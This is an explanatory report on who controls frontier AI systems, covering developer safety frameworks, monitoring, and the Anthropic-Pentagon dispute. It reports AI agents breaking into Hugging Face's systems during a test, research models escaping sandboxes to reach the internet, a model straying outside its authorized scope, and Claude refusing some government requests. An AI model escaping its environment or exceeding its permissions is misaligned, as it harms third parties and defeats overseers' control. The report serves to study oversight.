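# Who controls frontier AI systems under attack and in government use

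## What it means to control an AI system, and who holds each means of control

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers are the companies that train these models, and they decide what a model learns and what it refuses. Deployers are the ministries, agencies and contractors that put a model into use, and they decide which files it may open and which staff may use it. Users decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Each group has real power over the system, but that power does not include the powers of the other two.

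### One official's question

In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using Anthropic's general commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version the company makes for national-security users. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought the model's limits were malicious or even negligent.

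A model's answer to a request begins with its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer sets these numbers through training. Its computers process enormous amounts of text, and later examples of good and bad answers, adjusting the weights until the output comes closer to what the company wants. The weights that result also include a tendency to refuse certain requests.

The weights are often stored on computers that belong to a company other than the developer. Semafor reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, for classified military work, Claude reached its users through Amazon's top-secret cloud and a software platform made by the contractor Palantir. A contractor's platform can add standing instructions to an official's question, select which documents accompany it, and keep a copy of the exchange. The agency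 then sets permissions that determine which employees may log in, which databases the model may read, and whether it may send a letter or only draft one. The last means of control belongs to the person who acts on the answer. Some agencies require a person to accept the model's recommendation before it takes effect.

Someone at any of these points can block the request, and the official may not be able to tell who did. The CDC's staff were presumably entitled to ask their questions, but the remedy had to come from Anthropic, its partner companies and the government, which together arranged for the model to answer in a way that suited the agency's mission.

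### Seeing, limiting, changing and stopping

Effective control over an AI system means being able, in practice and in time, to see what the system does and to limit, change and stop it.

Seeing what an AI system does depends mostly on logs, which record what people asked, what the model answered and what it did. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that someone can later trace and verify what happened. But only people with access to the logs can use them this way. After the US operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an employee of Anthropic, which develops Claude, had to ask Palantir, a contractor, what part the model had played, according to Semafor. Anthropic denied that the company had expressed concern.

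Limits on an AI system can be in the model's weights, in separate software or in a contract. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that a developer or deployer uses to prevent harmful use. A limit that comes from training travels with the weights. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that restrictions Anthropic had encoded in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. A filter is a separate program that inspects requests and answers, and whoever runs the computers can leave it out. A usage policy is a still weaker barrier, because its contract terms prohibit customers from using the model in certain ways but don't physically stop them.

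Developers decide, at least initially, how strong their safeguards should be through safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which protections. Developers and governments test the safeguards with red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers worry most about the discovery of a universal bypass, or universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. Red teams show their employers where a system is weak, but their work limits nothing until someone fixes what they found.

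Changing a model is slower than patching ordinary software. In Claude's case, the district court accepted that Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one completely. The instructions, filters and permissions around a model can change much faster, often within the day, and that is enough for many purposes. Anyone who has the weights and the skill can also train the model further, which can improve it or make it worse.

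Stopping an AI system can mean closing an account, blocking a website at the firewall, removing a program from an agency's computers or switching off the machines that run the model. These acts vary widely in reach. An agency that blocks Claude for its own staff, for example, does not stop anyone else from using it.

All four abilities become less useful with delay, especially for controlling agents, which are models that use tools and take a series of actions with little or no human direction. An agent's authorized scope is the set of systems and actions someone has permitted it to use or take, and controlling the agent depends on noticing quickly when it goes outside that scope. If an agent acts once every ten seconds and its supervisor reads the log once an hour, up to 360 actions will have taken effect by the time the supervisor looks. Stopping the agent then prevents only later actions,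 so the supervisor doesn't control what the agent does within the hour, even with a complete log and the ability to stop it at any moment.

### Tracking and tracing

A person could hold all four abilities and use them without understanding the system. Philosophers have a stricter notion of control, called "meaningful human control", which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners in that debate widely agreed that people must keep such control over the use of force, but they lacked a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

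Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for control. That person may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. They may have so little information that they are just pressing a button when a light comes on, or they may misjudge what the machine can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend this theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

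The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie in between. A system that meets this condition would register children at a military target if, and only if, they were there, and its behaviour would change if the commander's reasons changed. A well-known program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies shows why good results are not enough. It scored very well on pictures like those it had trained on, but it was tracking snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a probabilistic system, such as a language model, can qualify if its reliability passes a threshold suited to the purpose.

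The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold that person to account. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave its use to the military, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon. No one in this example satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well and no one misuses the weapon. The same split could occur at a civilian agency if the developer's engineers knew where a model errs but the officials who sign for its output did not.

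Under tracing, a person can also be responsible for an outcome that nobody could have prevented in the final second, provided that someone exercised judgement earlier. Modern airliners, for example, carry systems that swerve automatically to avoid a collision. Pilots can override these systems but defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. A pilot can check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow a proper response, or rely on inspectors who have checked. Responsibility for a crash may then trace back to the pilot who skipped the check, or to a designer who misunderstood the system. The person responsible for the result may therefore be different from the person who had effective control at the moment of action.

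The account does not settle whose reasons the system should track, a question that bears directly on disputes between companies and governments. The 2018 paper accepts reasons from anyone along the chain, including designers, operators and legislators, and treats the choice among them as a moral question that the condition does not answer. It even counts a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack as being in control of the weapon. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter reading, in which the reasons have to be good ones, so a system that responds only to whatever happens to move its principal is not under meaningful control. The looser reading seems more useful for deciding who controls a system, because a government that successfully uses a model for a bad purpose controls it in the sense that should worry people.

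Both conditions become harder to meet with agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes cases where an agent responds perfectly to the most immediate reasons but fails to respond to more distant ones. For example, an agent told to clear a backlog of benefit claims might close every file as instructed but defeat the agency's purpose.

### When authority and effective control come apart

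Authority is the right to decide under law or contract. Whoever has authority often has effective control too, so the two are easy to confuse, but one order by a head of government showed how much they can differ.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The company had refused to give the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. According to the record before the district court, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect, and the General Services Administration told agencies that it was suspending Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The models were gone from the Treasury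 by the end of the following week. The President's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the technology, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

The President had the same authority over each of these bodies, but the model was more deeply integrated into the work of some than others. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the delay was meant to allow a seamless transition. Pentagon leaders called the supplier a risk to national security, yet they preferred six months of continued use to an immediate stop. Those six months may well include a comfortable margin, so the Pentagon might have been able to manage without Claude sooner.

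Authority can also be uncertain while a system is still running. The district court ruled in August that the order had been unlawful retaliation. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain under a different statute. Anthropic has urged the court to reconsider that decision, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

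A company's right to restrict how its AI is used does not always match its practical power to do so. Anthropic's contract let it forbid certain military uses of Claude, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. At the CDC, the company's limits delayed the work of a public agency over which it had no authority.

### Who holds what

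Who holds each means of control depends mainly on where the model's weights are. A hosted service runs on the computers of the developer or its partner, and customers use it over a network. A government may instead have a copy installed on systems that it or its contractors manage. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

| Means of control | Hosted service | Copy on government systems | Open-weight model |
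|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of the weights | Developer or its hosting partner | Government or its contractor | Anyone who downloads them |
| Training | Developer | Developer trains each version; government decides whether to install it | Developer at first, then anyone with a copy and the skill |
| Filters and live monitoring | Developer or partner | Government or contractor, sometimes with the developer's tools | Whoever runs the copy, if they want any |
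| Usage policy | Developer writes it and can close accounts | Developer negotiates it and must rely on the contract | Developer can write a licence but has no account to close |
| Permissions | Deployer, within what the service offers | Government and contractor | Whoever runs the copy |
| Logs | Developer or partner; deployer for its own software | Government and contractor | Whoever runs the copy |
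| Red teams | Developer, invited testers and anyone with an account | Government and its contractors; developer before delivery | Anyone |
| Stopping | Developer, host or deployer, each for its own part | Government or contractor | Each operator for one copy; nobody for all copies |

The middle column follows the district court's description of the arrangement for Claude at the Pentagon, and another contract could divide control differently. The entries for open-weight models follow from the fact that a developer cannot take back published weights once other people have copies.

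Moving a copy of a model onto government systems gives the government most of the means of control in the table, but leaves training with the developer. This helps explain why two courts stressed opposite facts about the same product. The district court stressed that Anthropic could not reach or shut down a model after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that the company's restrictions were already inside it. The "government" in the table also covers several parties. The security office that approves a model, the contractor that runs it and the official who reads its answers may know very little about what the others can do.

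Four situations put these arrangements under pressure. Skilled testers attack the safeguards with time and expertise that ordinary users lack. Hostile states may misuse accounts, steal weights or download those that developers publish. In government work, officials come to rely on a model and put their names to its recommendations. And some people use these systems so heavily, for hours a day or for one decision after another, that their control over their own judgement is also in doubt.

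There are roughly three views on who controls frontier AI systems. The first is that developers do, since they train the models, design the safeguards and can withdraw a hosted service. The second is that a government which depends on a system must control it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, objects to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The third view is that nobody has dependable control, because determined attackers get past safeguards and agents can act before anyone with the power to stop them notices.

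## The view that developers control the systems they build

People who think developers control their systems point to the many powers one company holds over a model it hosts. The company trains the model, decides who may open an account and which functions each account can use, filters the traffic, and can withdraw the model.

Developers use these powers routinely, usually without needing anyone's consent. In November 2026 Anthropic changed its usage policy to forbid sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, and to add controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026), Anthropic enforces the ban on cruelty mainly by letting the model end the conversation. OpenAI bans accounts that show suspicious activity, and ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes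 OpenAI's plan for a trusted-partner scheme open only to known groups.

OpenAI used several of these powers on one model, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company allowed only limited internal use, under monitoring. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that, after seeing unwanted behaviour during this use that its tests had missed, it paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. It did not need anyone outside the company to act, and outsiders probably could not have done so.

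### How a safety framework works

Executives who made safety decisions case by case would be hard to trust, so developers commit themselves in advance through safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the company can put the right protections in place.

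OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The process starts with a capability threshold, a written description of what a model must be able to do to count as dangerous. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal.

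OpenAI tests each model against these descriptions with automated benchmarks and expert assessments to determine which protections it needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This makes sense because a model that can break into hardened systems is a danger to the company's own network.

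In the last step, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Whether risk has been "sufficiently minimized" is a matter of judgement, and everyone who makes that judgement works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

### Astra, from suspicion to restricted release

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through this process in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after several days of internal tests OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

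Eleven days later, much of that work was still paused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers had to move each job to a more secure environment before it could resume, and that they moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not previously monitored every training run in which a model used tools.

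By 1 September the evidence was firmer. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led trials, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

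The protections had to deal with both customers misusing Astra and Astra exceeding its permissions. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often (it refused 91.5% in the company's own bypass tests, against 59% for Sol). It also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and added a monitor that can halt a task. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient for release but warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

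OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to other defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, defenders get early access because the company believes they have a brief window to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can obtain similar capabilities. Only a company that hosts its model can stage access this way, because it can give two customers different functions of the same system.

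The Astra case mostly supports the developers' view. OpenAI's framework prompted it to go from a suspicion to a decision within 25 days, and to change both its research and its product. But the company's tests found the dangerous capability only after training had produced it. When OpenAI first had reason to think Astra was a Critical model, part of the work on it lacked the protections that the company now thought necessary.

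### What restraint has cost

The developers' case is stronger because they have accepted delays and expense to keep some of their promises of restraint. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Experts interviewed for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the break-in had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing.

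A second pause in training began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, during the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said it then repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for shutting jobs down.

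Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held the model back, and said it makes such decisions because it needs more time to meet safety standards. This is more convincing evidence of restraint than a delayed experiment, since customers would have started paying for the model immediately.

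Anthropic has made similar choices. In August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026) describes the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in general release. Mathur's account, in which the start of pre-training moved from November to January, is more specific and probably more accurate.

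Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the newly listed company's shares rose 8%, although a single day's price can reflect other news. The article also reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

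The pauses were a real sacrifice, but they lasted weeks and affected training and use inside the companies. Withdrawing a model that customers had already built into their work would be a harder test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cautioned in August that a temporary pause may not be enough.

### Who may change the rules

A company that chooses to pause development can also decide when to resume, and it can rewrite the framework that requires it to pause. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

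Anthropic reasoned that one company's restraint does not restrain its rivals. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world could become less safe. The argument is serious, but it weakens the view that developers are in control, because a developer that cannot reasonably stop unless its rivals do too has less control over its own model than its technical powers suggest.

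In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complained that Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also said Anthropic had been the first to write a second, weaker "compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

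Amodei's list shows that Anthropic has made sacrifices, but Calvin was asking what the company must do next time, which past sacrifices don't establish. The November delay fits both positions. Anthropic held back its next model nine months after dropping the pledge, so it could stop without the pledge. But nothing in its own rules seems to have required the delay, so outsiders cannot count on another one.

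Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, since early definitions were partly guesswork, and METR counts regular updating among the common elements of these frameworks. But a company can also redraw a threshold that its own model is approaching.

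Developers also assess their own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company aimed to build an in-house method for finding bypasses that would match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October, nearly three months early, Anthropic concluded that it had succeeded and took the goal off its list. Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had been met, though its conclusion may well be right.

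OpenAI's rules have recently become stricter. At the end of September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the framework to formalise this practice. By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

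These rules also need people to apply them, and there is some dispute about who does so at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Both companies now ask for rules that would also bind their competitors, so they evidently do not regard their own frameworks as enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The proposal does not specify who would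 enforce the limits. According to Mathur, Amodei goes further and wants regulators to be able to block both commercial releases and internal training.

### Hosting and noticing

The developer's powers also depend on where the model is. OpenAI can act very quickly on its own machines. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and reports that OpenAI already had the means to take down the models it serves to customers. Neither method works on a stolen copy. Anthropic's measures in November included building highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Amodei also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A developer can have just as little control over a copy it hands over willingly, as the district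 court found about Claude at the Pentagon.

Even on a hosted service, someone has to notice the problem first. Training does not remove that need, because it does not reliably produce the behaviour developers specify. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

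The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stopped an agent.

OpenAI did better in September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the research model's internet access within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In the replay, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before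 they breached Hugging Face. Such early notice would probably have been enough to prevent the worst of the damage, although a replay of a known incident is an easier test than a new one.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI missed before it had this system. The company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested that claim. But OpenAI needed a review to find some of this activity, so it did not notice all of it when it happened.

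## The view that the government using a system must control it

A developer that can withhold a model from the public can also withhold it from its own government, or supply it with conditions attached. Some people object to that power however carefully a company uses it. They think a government that uses an AI system to defend a country must decide what the system may do, because the government is responsible for the result.

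The Pentagon argued for this view in a dispute with Anthropic that reached two federal courts in 2026. Their positions were closer than the bitterness of the dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a public statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting that the company's worries were "understandable".

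### The Pentagon's case

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum for the whole department. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services. The clause makes the law the contract's only limit on use, and the Pentagon's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what the law allows.

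The main argument for the clause is accountability. Voters can remove a president who wages war badly, and commanders answer to the president for their operations, but Anthropic's executives answer to neither voters nor the president. Thayer concedes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier that becomes part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The military can make other plans if a supplier declines at the start, but units that already depend on a product may have nothing to use if its supplier later objects.

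That charge only partly fits Anthropic. Its usage policy for military work had always included these limits, and the Pentagon knew about them when it granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted different terms.

Someone also has to interpret a contractual limit, perhaps during an operation. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute arose over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way, and the department could not be sure that the model would perform as needed. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Even if he is right, an officer whose plans depend on Claude has to guess how Anthropic would interpret "lethal autonomous warfare".

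The model itself might also refuse a task. Anthropic trains Claude to follow what it calls a constitution, a document of broad principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way can decline a task that no specific rule forbids, so nobody can list in advance everything it will refuse. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

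This operational worry is the most persuasive part of the Pentagon's case, but an any-lawful-use clause does little to address it. The clause changes what the contract permits but doesn't change the model's weights, so a supplier can sign it in good faith and still deliver a model that refuses a lawful order.

The worry also applies to every supplier. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that trust was the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic. The government's lawyers said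 that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that the Pentagon therefore could not rely on it to protect the integrity of its models. According to Lawfare, they also raised the possibility that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into Claude to enforce its policies.

The department knew about Anthropic's two limits, which were in writing and which the company was arguing about with it by email. A hidden limit would be a serious matter, since a customer cannot plan around a restriction it doesn't know about.

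### Anthropic's two limits

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms already let the Pentagon do much that ordinary customers could not, including offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some kinds of intelligence collection. In the negotiations the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

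The appeals court said that, in practice, the first would mean Claude could independently identify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for attacking it had been met, and launch the strike. Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The danger of a mistake also grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

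The Pentagon and Anthropic both had fears about reliability. The Pentagon feared that a model would fail to fire when it should, while Anthropic feared that it would fire when it should not. Testing could in principle reduce both fears. Anthropic's objection is also about what Claude cannot do today, so it might not apply to a better model in two years.

Anthropic gave a different reason for its limit on surveillance, arguing that AI changes what is possible in watching Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds millions of separate records of purchases, journeys and online posts. No team of analysts could read them all, so the law may never have needed to forbid combining them into a profile of each citizen. A model could do that work cheaply. An any-lawful-use clause offers no protection here, because this use may be lawful. Anthropic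 also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the official using it had intended, which is again a concern about reliability.

The company has a weaker claim to decide this second limit. A developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, but it has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a free country should accept, and many people outside the company have thought about that question for longer. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a good reason for a company not to sell something, but it gives a government little reason to accept the company's terms.

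Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its work off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier. The offer bears on the argument about a veto because a supplier that helps its customer leave is refusing a sale, which Thayer accepts it may do. But Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Leaving takes months, so the offer would have been little help for an operation the following week.

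### From the autumn talks to the ban

The negotiation began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting all lawful uses by the department and its contractors. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Hegseth's January memorandum then made this demand a rule for every AI supplier.

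Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies, and he returned to the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. Press reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

They met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors, that none of them had raised such concerns, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said that he did not call Claude unsafe or insecure, and her account is undisputed. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department,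 the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later treated the second threat as evidence against the first, because the government was proposing to call the same company both indispensable and dangerous. A department that expected sabotage would probably not want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it. Still, the two positions are not strictly contradictory, since an army can depend on a product and distrust its maker.

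Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the government-wide ban. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth went further that day, announcing that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* said at the time that nothing indicated the department had put the designation into effect yet.

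On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, that removing it was necessary to protect national security, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also declared the matter urgent, which allowed him to act before hearing Anthropic's side. Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's entire written rationale, and he wrote it after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged in California. Yet Michael and Amodei kept exchanging emails until 4 March, and even after the orders the department pursued a contract with Anthropic, writing that "we are very close here".

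Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, and the other challenges went to Lin's court in San Francisco. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, but that the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

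### Two definitions of risk

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The outcomes differ largely because of two definitions of "supply chain risk".

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate its design or operation |
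| Ruling on Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion |

Congress passed § 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks. Lawfare calls the verbs in the law espionage verbs that describe covert, hostile acts. Lin held that they did not cover a company that openly and in good faith enforced restrictions in its contract. She also found the designation arbitrary, and the Pentagon conceded making procedural errors.

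The other law, § 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies to "any person", including an American company, so the case turned on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that a law about sabotage and malice must require a bad motive throughout. The majority disagreed, because people can manipulate a thing without meaning harm. The judges reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

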